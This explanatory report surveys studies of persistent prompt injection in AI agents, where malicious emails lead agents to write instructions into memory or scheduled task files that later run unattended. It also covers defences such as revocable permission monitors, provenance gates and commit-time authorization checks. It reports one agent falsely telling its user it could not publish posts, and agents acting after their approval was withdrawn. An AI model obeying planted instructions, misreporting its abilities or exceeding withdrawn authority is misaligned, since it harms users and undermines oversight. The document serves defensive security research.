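Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested both routes in Nanobot, an agent similar to OpenClaw. Nanobot puts the memory file into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and tells the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. By default, it also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to read the task file. The simulated attackers could not edit either file themselves and could use only prompt injection, so they had to get the agent to write the instruction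 down.

Suppose Carla's agent reads a malicious email on Monday and adds to its file a task to send each day's new invoices to an outside address. When the session closes, the agent loses its working context, including the email. On Tuesday the heartbeat starts a new session, and the agent finds the task among its own notes. Whether the invoices are sent depends on what Carla has done in the meantime.

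| Carla's action since Monday | Result on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| None | The agent sends the invoices |
| She revoked the agent's access to her mail | The task fails, but works again if she reconnects her mail |
| She deleted the task | The agent doesn't attempt it, but her mail stays open to other attacks |
| She reset the agent's sandbox | The task survives if the file is stored outside the sandbox |

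### What CarryoverBench measured

CarryoverBench, Xu and colleagues' test set, covers 12 everyday scenarios, such as shopping, banking and booking travel. Of its 101 attack tasks, 35 try to cause harm during the request in which the agent first reads the malicious text, 30 use the task file and 36 use the memory file. The agent's tools were dummies, so the attacks sent no real mail and moved no real money. The tools also stayed available in later sessions, so retained access was a built-in assumption of the benchmark.

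Xu and colleagues separately scored planting, in which the agent wrote the instruction into a file, and triggering, in which it acted on the instruction in a later session. After each planting session, they ran five more rounds, each with a fresh agent and no chat history. The table gives the number of attack tasks at each stage.

| Model | Planted in task file (of 30) | Triggered, round 1 | Triggered, round 5 | Planted in memory (of 36) | Triggered, round 1 | Triggered, round 5 |
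|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

Planting rates ranged from 3 to 93 percent for the task file and from 8 to 67 percent for the memory file. The model mattered far more than the attacker's wording. When Xu and colleagues tested eight styles of wording on a travel-booking task, the most and least effective styles differed by about 15 percentage points, while the models differed by about 81.

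Once an instruction was in the task file, the agent nearly always acted on it in at least one of the five rounds. GPT-5.4, Claude and GLM-5 did so for every planted task, and Qwen did so for 25 of 28. GPT-5.4 stored only one planted task and Claude only three, so the models that stored many give better evidence.

Xu and colleagues report no measurable decay over the five rounds. The counts for three models fell by one or two through the task file, and Gemini's count rose by two through the memory file, but these changes are too small to establish a trend. The stored file stayed the same from round to round, so the agent had little reason to behave differently. However, five heartbeats cover only about two and a half hours of normal operation, so the test cannot establish what would happen over several weeks.

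In one attack, an email that appeared to come from a colleague asked the agent to restore a weekly status report to its task file. GLM-5 added the task, and at the next heartbeat it sent another colleague a report containing the attacker's link. GPT-5.4 got the same email but did not change the file, and told the user that it would not set up an automatic job based on an email.

When a user was present, GLM-5 acted on fewer than half of the instructions in its memory file, because it hesitated to send anything to an unfamiliar address and asked the user first. During a heartbeat, with nobody to ask, it usually went ahead. In one case its caution also blocked legitimate posts, because it stopped the attack by wrongly telling the user that it could not publish on social media.

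Whether an agent acts on an instruction planted in its memory also depends on what the user asks for next. In their main test, Xu and colleagues always made the later request related to the original job, but they then tried other kinds of request. When the user repeated the original request, Qwen acted on 16 of 28 planted instructions and GLM-5 on four of six. When the user reworded it, Qwen acted on 15 and GLM-5 on five. Neither model acted on any when the user asked for something different, even in the same field. A false payment address in memory may therefore do nothing until the user's next order, whereas a scheduled task runs without a request.

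### How a low planting rate adds up

An agent that reads its task file every 30 minutes can act on an instruction planted there 48 times a day. Suppose 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.4, which has the lowest planting rate of the models at 3.3 percent, each read one malicious email. Of these, 33 would store the instruction. If they acted on it every time they read the file, they would carry out 1,584 harmful runs on the first day and 47,520 in 30 days.

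Single-request attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 22.9 percent of cases. Against the same 1,000 agents, such an attack would cause 229 harmful actions and then stop. The 33 agents with a planted task would exceed that total at their seventh heartbeat, after three and a half hours.

The estimate is rough because the 3.3 percent comes from one success in 30, and Xu and colleagues give a range of 0 to 11 percent. Counting runs also overstates some kinds of harm. An attacker who has already copied a mailbox gains only the new messages by copying it again, although 48 false payment requests in Carla's name could do 48 times the damage of one.

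If the 33 agents can use mail during only two heartbeats each morning, they have 66 chances a day to misuse it instead of 1,584. This limit greatly reduces the number of messages they can send. It protects the mailbox less, because a single morning run can read everything that arrived since the day before.

Users can also reduce the number of heartbeats. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, which documents the agent's earlier task file, describes a setting that limits heartbeats to chosen hours. Running them only from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. would leave about 26 chances a day for a planted instruction to run.

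OpenClaw has since retired that file. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* says that each scheduled check is now a separate job with its own notes. The agent can update those notes while the job runs, without gaining access to other jobs. The default check still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. If the agent reads a malicious email during a check, it could presumably still save text from the email in that job's notes and read it again in the next run.

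### Three defences made of text

Xu and colleagues tested three defences on Claude, GLM-5 and Qwen:

- **Principles.** The agent's instructions included general safety rules, such as making lasting changes only when the user explicitly asks for them.
- **Permission to edit.** The instructions told the agent that it could change or remove entries in its stored files.
- **Labels.** The runtime marked the contents of stored files as untrusted before passing them to the model.

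All three mainly reduced planting. With the principles, GLM-5 planted one task in its task file instead of 12, and Claude planted nothing in either file. But Claude's score on its legitimate work fell from 87.9 to 78.6 percent, and Qwen planted 30 instructions in memory, up from 24.

With the labels, planting across both files fell from 52 to 37 of 66 cases for Qwen, from 21 to 14 for GLM-5 and from 11 to 2 for Claude. It is unclear how much of the drop the labels caused. The runtime did not label empty files, and the files apparently started empty, so the agent may not have seen a label before it wrote the instruction. Some of the drop may also be ordinary variation, since the number of planted memory entries differed by three or four between two sets of runs without any defence.

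The agents that had permission to edit their files did not change or delete any planted entry in the five rounds. Their instructions also told them to follow the files' contents, which makes this result less alarming. The test therefore showed that agents do not clean up on their own initiative, but it did not measure whether they could find a malicious entry if asked to look for one.

Planted instructions usually still triggered under all three defences. For the principles, this finding depends almost entirely on Qwen, because the other two models planted only two instructions between them, but there is a plausible explanation. In the planting session, the agent can see that the request came from an email. Later it sees only an entry in its own file, which looks just like one the user wanted. Another warning gives the model more text to weigh against that entry, but if the session has no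 access to mail, the agent cannot send the invoices even if the model believes the entry is genuine.

### The same attacks on Hermes

Xu and colleagues also ran the 36 memory attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent runtime from Nous Research. The attacks succeeded less often there, but every tested model was still vulnerable.

| Model | Successful memory attacks on Nanobot (of 36) | On Hermes (of 36) |
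|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues credit the models for the improvement, because Claude and GPT-5.4 more often recognised the malicious text as untrusted when they worked in Hermes. Hermes's own protections do not explain it, since its scanner flagged none of the 89 files containing malicious text and its periodic memory review never removed an entry. Qwen's drop, the largest in absolute terms, still has no clear explanation.

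Compliance also fell on Hermes, where Qwen acted on 67 percent of its planted instructions in the first round and 33 percent in the fifth. The instruction stayed in memory, but the agent had found its own earlier output and concluded that the job was done.

The Hermes test left out Gemini because it was too slow there. It also left out the scheduled route because Hermes's scheduled jobs start a separate agent, whereas Nanobot wakes the one that wrote the task. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Hermes now also has a recurring prompt that runs inside the current conversation, so a closer comparison may be possible. CarryoverBench did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 on either runtime.

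### Where other studies agree and differ

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, from June 2026, measured the same process in five models (GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) using 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance. On average, the agent stored the malicious content in 77 percent of cases. The stored content returned to the model's context in 86 percent of those cases, and when it returned, it had the intended effect 65 percent of the time. Overall, 42 percent of attacks succeeded.

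Files that the runtime always loads came back in every later session, while entries that the agent had to search for came back only about half the time. Moving a memory out of the always-loaded file could therefore prevent some attacks, but the agent would also miss some of the user's genuine preferences.

Four widely used filters for prompt injection detected at most 15 percent of the attacks in the first session and at most 36 percent when the stored text returned in a later session. Like the tests on Nanobot, these results suggest that checking text is not enough.

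*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026), a study of coding agents, found planting much harder. In preliminary work, Claude Code and Codex rarely stored malicious instructions from outside material, so the researchers put the instructions in the files directly. This is a realistic starting point, because developers often copy such files from public repositories. The table shows how often an agent followed each instruction in ten trials, and how often the instructions were still in the files at the end of a longer three-session test.

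| Agent and model | Add code that reads a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a certain credit card | Instruction still stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

The difference in planting rates is smaller than it first appears. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the makers of Codex and Claude Code, had the lowest planting rates in CarryoverBench too. The agents also differ, and Nanobot's instruction to apply saved preferences without confirmation may make its memory easier to exploit. In all three studies, stored text can be dangerous once it is in place, and the danger varies greatly between models.

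In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, both Codex models often removed the instruction about the private key and replaced it with a security rule, and Haiku removed the credit card rule in four of ten runs. Xu and colleagues saw no deletions. One likely reason for the difference is that the files in Gadgil and colleagues' workspace told the agents to maintain those files and to make changes without asking.

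Even so, Opus 4.7 usually left malicious instructions in place. It recognised the credit card rule as an injection, refused to follow it and asked the user whether to delete it. If the user doesn't reply and later switches to a cheaper model, that model may follow the rule. Automatic deletion is also risky. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which repairing an agent's memory often removed harmless entries along with the malicious one.

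*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared places to store an instruction, using 1,896 cases and seven models. Reusable skills, which are saved directions for a type of task, were the most vulnerable. Some models that resisted an attack within one request still failed when the same kind of attack was spread over two. An ordinary prompt injection test may therefore make an agent with stored state look safer than it is.

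Withdrawing an agent's access would not prevent every harm in these studies. An agent can recommend the wrong credit card without access to any account, and a user who trusts a false answer may make a harmful payment themselves. In the June study, attacks that planted false facts succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for attacks that changed the agent's actions.

### Reducing the access of unattended runs

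Two research groups recommend controls outside the model, but neither tested its recommendations. Xu and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's capabilities and the outside addresses it can contact, and quarantining changes to stored files. Gadgil and colleagues recommend permission boundaries and explicit review of changes to important files.

The simplest measure is to give a scheduled run only the access its job needs. Suppose Carla wants a reminder every morning about unpaid invoices. The job has to read billing records and message her, but it doesn't need access to her mailbox or permission to message anyone else. A planted instruction to forward the invoices to a stranger would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor with an optional profile that records the authority a session's task requires. Text from an attacker cannot widen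 that authority.

Restricting recipients would not stop every attack. GLM-5 sent the report with the attacker's link to a real colleague's address, which such a rule would probably allow. Carla's job could also send her a malicious link.

Starting a fresh session does not necessarily reduce access either. Scheduled jobs in Hermes get a new session but keep "the normal static tool list", according to Nous Research. By default, Hermes does block scheduled jobs from running shell commands that would normally need approval because they are dangerous. This limits what unattended jobs can do, but an ordinary email would presumably not count as a dangerous command. Nous Research also warns that its rules for refusing commands guard against an agent's honest mistakes and do not contain a hostile process. For containment, it recommends an isolated environment or restricted network access.

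*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a similar block on dangerous commands, with agents that retrieved a revoked policy from storage. Without a defence, nine models used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs and sent out a secret in nine runs. With the block, they used a dangerous tool in 62 runs and sent out a secret in seven, so they evidently still had a way to reach the secret and send it. Two defences that acted before the agent read the policy worked much better, but they controlled what the agent read without reducing its access.

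*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes checking where an action came from before allowing it. The runtime records the source of everything the agent reads and attaches those sources to whatever the agent writes, so rewording an email doesn't hide its origin. If an untrusted source contributed to an action such as scheduling a job or sending a message, a gate outside the model blocks it until the owner approves that exact action on a separate device.

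In Maloyan and Namiot's main example, an email recommends a daily health check, and the agent saves a note about it. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the check, without realising that it will report to the attacker's address. When they gave a model this request along with OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content, the model created the harmful job in 19 of 20 trials. Their gate blocked the job in a simulation. The software passes 42 tests of its own logic, but they leave measuring its effect on real attacks to a later study.

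The gate could also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. It checks everything in the agent's working context, so after the agent reads one email from an untrusted sender, the owner must approve every message the agent tries to send in that session. An overnight job would have to wait until the owner woke up.

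## PORTICO, a system that withdraws access when a subtask ends

A scheduled job given only the access it needs still keeps that access until the job ends. Progent and PAuth, described earlier, fit an agent's permissions to its current task. PORTICO, an experimental coding-agent system presented in *Lingering Authority*, also gives temporary permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them when that part is finished.

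### How access opens and closes

PORTICO is a monitor, a program that sits between the language model and its tools and uses a task contract to decide whether each tool call may run. A person or team prepares the contract before the agent starts. It lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end each temporary permission.

To get more access, the model requests a resource and specifies what it will do with it. If a rule in the contract covers the request, the monitor issues a numbered handle, such as `g0001:r1`, which the model can use from its next turn. The handle points to an entry in the monitor's records that lists the task, the resource, the permitted action and the period when the handle is valid. The monitor checks the handle every time the model uses it, whereas a file handle keeps working after the file's owner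 withdraws permission.

The permission ends when the monitor receives a trusted signal. This can be a passing test that the monitor ran, a notice from the workflow software that the subtask is complete, or a person's decision to withdraw access. The model cannot end or extend the permission by writing that it has finished or needs more time. After the signal, the monitor removes the handle from the options it shows the model. If the model sends the old handle anyway, the monitor refuses the call before it has any effect.

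### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose Dana, the developer from the earlier example, asks her agent to add a timeout to a program and then update the documentation. Her contract gives the agent access to the program, its tests and the documentation from the start. The agent may also request the configuration file, but only during the timeout subtask.

1. The agent requests permission to read and change the configuration file. The monitor finds the matching rule and issues a handle.
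2. On its next turn, the agent opens the file through the handle and sets the timeout to 30 seconds.
3. The monitor runs the timeout tests. They pass, so it closes the permission and removes the handle from the agent's options.
4. While updating the documentation, the agent reads injected text telling it to change the server address in the configuration file. It tries to do so with the old handle.
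5. The monitor finds that the handle's period has ended and refuses the call. The file stays as it was.

The injected text might instead cause the agent to request the file again. Dana's contract prevents this because it allows the request only during the timeout subtask. If it allowed the request at any time, the agent could get a new handle, and closing the old one would achieve little.

PORTICO would not have stopped the change if the agent had read the injected text at step two, when the handle was still valid.

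### What the tests measured

The main test compared PORTICO with a system that had the same contract and issued the same permissions at the same turns but never withdrew them. Both ran on the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. After a subtask ended, the agent tried to reread a file using its earlier permission. PORTICO refused the attempt in all ten runs, and the comparison system allowed it in all ten. Both completed the task every time.

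Three smaller tests, with six cases each, checked whether old permissions could be reused to make changes. Two covered file changes, changes to version-control data and network connections, and the third covered only file changes. PORTICO blocked every attempt, and the comparison system allowed every one. In one test, a live model was told to reuse the old handle, while the other two followed fixed scripts.

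The two systems differed only in whether they withdrew permissions, so that difference clearly explains the gap in their results. But the result was almost certain in advance, because PORTICO's code rejects closed handles and the comparison system's code does not. The ten runs confirm that the software works as designed in these scenarios, and more runs would add little. They cannot show how often an agent would try to reuse a permission in ordinary work, or how much harm that would do. In the main test, the contract did not class the repeated reading as a forbidden action.

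Task success was equal in the main test, but not in all the others:

| Test | Completed with PORTICO | Completed with the comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse after closing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 (permissions never withdrawn) |
| 37 coding tasks, five runs each | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185 (fixed list of permissions) |
| 14 tasks in real code repositories | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 (permissions never withdrawn) |
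| Further repository tests with other models | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 (permissions never withdrawn) |

In the last row, PORTICO failed to complete about a quarter of the cases. Some contracts closed a permission too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some models did not request a new one. A developer who loses a quarter of the agent's work may well switch the monitor off. But the agent completed 87 percent of the 37 coding tasks when it could request temporary permissions, compared with 21 percent when it had only its initial ones.

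PORTICO also took no forbidden actions in 85 runs designed to tempt the agent, while an agent with a fixed list of permissions broke the rules in 82 percent of them. The same contract set PORTICO's limits and defined what counted as a violation, so a violation rate near zero was to be expected. No system took a forbidden action in the 14 repository tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence of a safety benefit.

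### What the monitor cannot reach

PORTICO's guarantees depend on every tool call passing through the monitor. If the agent can start a program that writes to files directly, closing a handle will not stop that program.

The catalogue of what each tool does also has to be correct. Suppose it lists Dana's test command as read-only, but the tests rewrite the configuration file. The monitor would then let the command change the file after the permission had closed. PORTICO refuses commands it cannot classify or asks a person to approve them, but that doesn't help when someone has classified a command wrongly.

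Withdrawing an agent's access may also fail to stop work that another system has already accepted. An agent might queue a job at 10:00, lose its permission at 10:05, and have the job run on another computer at 10:10. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that cancelling a task, ending a process or revoking a token can leave such jobs in place. PORTICO does not revoke tokens held by outside services either.

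Zhu and Wang propose that each service have a barrier at the point where it carries out an action. The service must also account for everything it accepted before the barrier took effect. If it can't, the system reports that it cannot confirm whether the access has ended. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action went ahead in all three runs without a barrier, and the barrier stopped it in both runs that had one.

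### What an agent has to remember about permissions

A long-running agent often shortens its working context by replacing old messages with a summary. If the agent's record of permissions is only in that context, the summary may omit something that matters later. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct list of current permissions is not enough when someone can withdraw those permissions.

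Suppose a firm lets a manager's agent export data, and that agent passes the permission on to a reporting agent. The firm may also have authorized the reporting agent directly. If the firm then withdraws the manager's agent's permission, the reporting agent keeps access only if it has that direct authorization. A summary stating that "the reporting agent may export data" is accurate before the withdrawal in either case, but it doesn't contain enough information to decide whether the agent should keep access afterward.

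Choi and colleagues calculate how much a system has to store. If nobody can withdraw a permission, the system needs one yes-or-no entry for each agent, or *N* entries for *N* agents. If people can withdraw it, the system has to record who gave it to whom. Each agent could have received it from the firm or from any of the other *N* − 1 agents, so there are *N*² possible entries. For ten agents, the record grows from 10 entries to 100.

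The proof arranges the agents in a line, with the firm authorizing the first agent, the first authorizing the second, and so on. Extra permissions that skip ahead in the line don't change who can act today, but any of them could determine who keeps access after a withdrawal. With *N* agents, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra permissions. That means one for two agents, as in the export example, and 45 for ten. Ten agents can therefore have 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, histories that give everyone the same access today but can require different decisions later.

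Even with 100 agents, the 10,000 yes-or-no entries take up little more than a kilobyte of storage. The danger is that a summary can look complete when necessary entries are missing.

To test this, Choi and colleagues built pairs of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a withdrawal. A model scored only if it got both answers right. Four open-weight models, given an automatic extract of at most 256 tokens, got zero to two of 16 pairs right. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the extract. The two extracts in each of its pairs were identical, so no model could have worked out both answers from them.

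Another test let models write their own notes, with enough room for a complete record. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right from its notes and 94 from an exact record. Gemma 4 got 61 right from its notes and 88 from an exact record. The models kept poor records despite having enough room, so more room alone would not have been enough.

A safer design keeps the record outside the model and checks it before each action. In 128 test cases, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions, and software that relied on the model's decision carried out all eight. In a separate set of runs, Qwen again attempted eight, but software that checked a trusted record blocked them all. PORTICO also keeps its permission records outside the model, in the monitor, so shortening the agent's context does not delete them.

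### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

After a crash or mistake, software can restore an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and let it try again. Restoring the agent does not undo the payments it has already made or the emails it has already sent.

Suppose an agent has approval to pay a supplier $500. It makes the payment but crashes before recording it. The restored agent still has the approval and no sign that it has paid, so it pays again. A bank can usually catch a repeated payment by its reference number, because an ordinary program sends the same number when it retries. A language model may generate a new number, and the bank then treats the request as a new payment.

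Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They warn that a dishonest payee who can crash the agent could cause the second payment deliberately.

Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval that it has already used. In one example, a manager's approval to delete one customer's data is later used to delete another's. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted both attempts at reuse, while one that kept its own list of used approvals refused every attempt.

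PORTICO would have the same weakness if a checkpoint included the monitor's records. Restoring the checkpoint would make a closed handle valid again, so PORTICO has to keep those records where the agent's software cannot roll them back.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new action with that record. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, it would receive the earlier result and no money would move. If it tried to pay someone else, the software would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. They had not built the system when they published the proposal, and the second model could make mistakes.

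Changing when the agent saves its record does not solve the problem. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action and the recording of that action. When the agent acted first, 90 workflows failed, typically because it repeated the action after the restore. Recording the action first led to 93 failures, typically because the restored agent skipped an action it had never taken.

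The service therefore has to recognise a repeated action. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that single-use tokens are not enough, because an agent that retries may receive a new token for the same approval. Their system keeps a lasting record of the approval and sends the same identifier with every retry. The bank can then return the result of the first payment. If the bank ignores the identifier, the system cannot guarantee that only one payment takes place.

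### Permission that ends before an action takes effect

An agent may prepare an action while it has permission and carry it out after the permission has ended. Suppose Dana approves the release of a new version of her program at 10:00. The agent prepares the release, she withdraws her approval at 10:05, and the agent asks a service to publish it at 10:10. The program hasn't changed, so a service that checks only for the right version will publish it.

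In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes checking permission at the moment of commitment, when the service makes the change permanent. The check and the change must happen as one indivisible step to avoid the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw described earlier. PORTICO has a similar gap when a permission closes while a tool call is under way. Its tests avoided the problem by handling one request at a time.

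The service also has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose Dana approves version 7, then approves version 8 and withdraws the second approval. If the service checks separately whether any approval is active and whether any approval covers version 8, both checks pass, even though no active approval covers version 8.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 corrected security flaws of this general kind in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

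He also tested whether agents would notice that their authority had changed. In 36 runs per model, the approval or another necessary condition changed after the agent started work. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authorization when the service did not check permission itself.

| Model | No warning | Warning sent to the agent | Agent could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
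| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a warning, the agents could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with their tools, so many of the failures do not reflect disobedience. The option to check helped only if the agent used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Warnings worked much better, but in 12 of its 15 failures after a warning, Qwen had sent the change before the warning could reach it.

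A check at the service works whether or not the agent notices that its approval has been withdrawn. In a test with the coding agent OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models tried to publish code after their approval had been withdrawn. A service that checked only the code's version published it in all 12 runs, while one that also checked the approval refused all 12 and still allowed 12 legitimate releases. After 11 of the refusals, the agent followed its instructions and published to a test environment for which it had separate approval.

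The check is harder to arrange when one service stores the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the second uses up as it makes the change. If Dana withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the agent can still publish until the reservation expires. A shorter reservation narrows that gap but leaves less time for slow connections. The whole process, including the checks, typically took about 50 milliseconds when requests came one at a time. When 16 agents worked at once through a single busy program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds.
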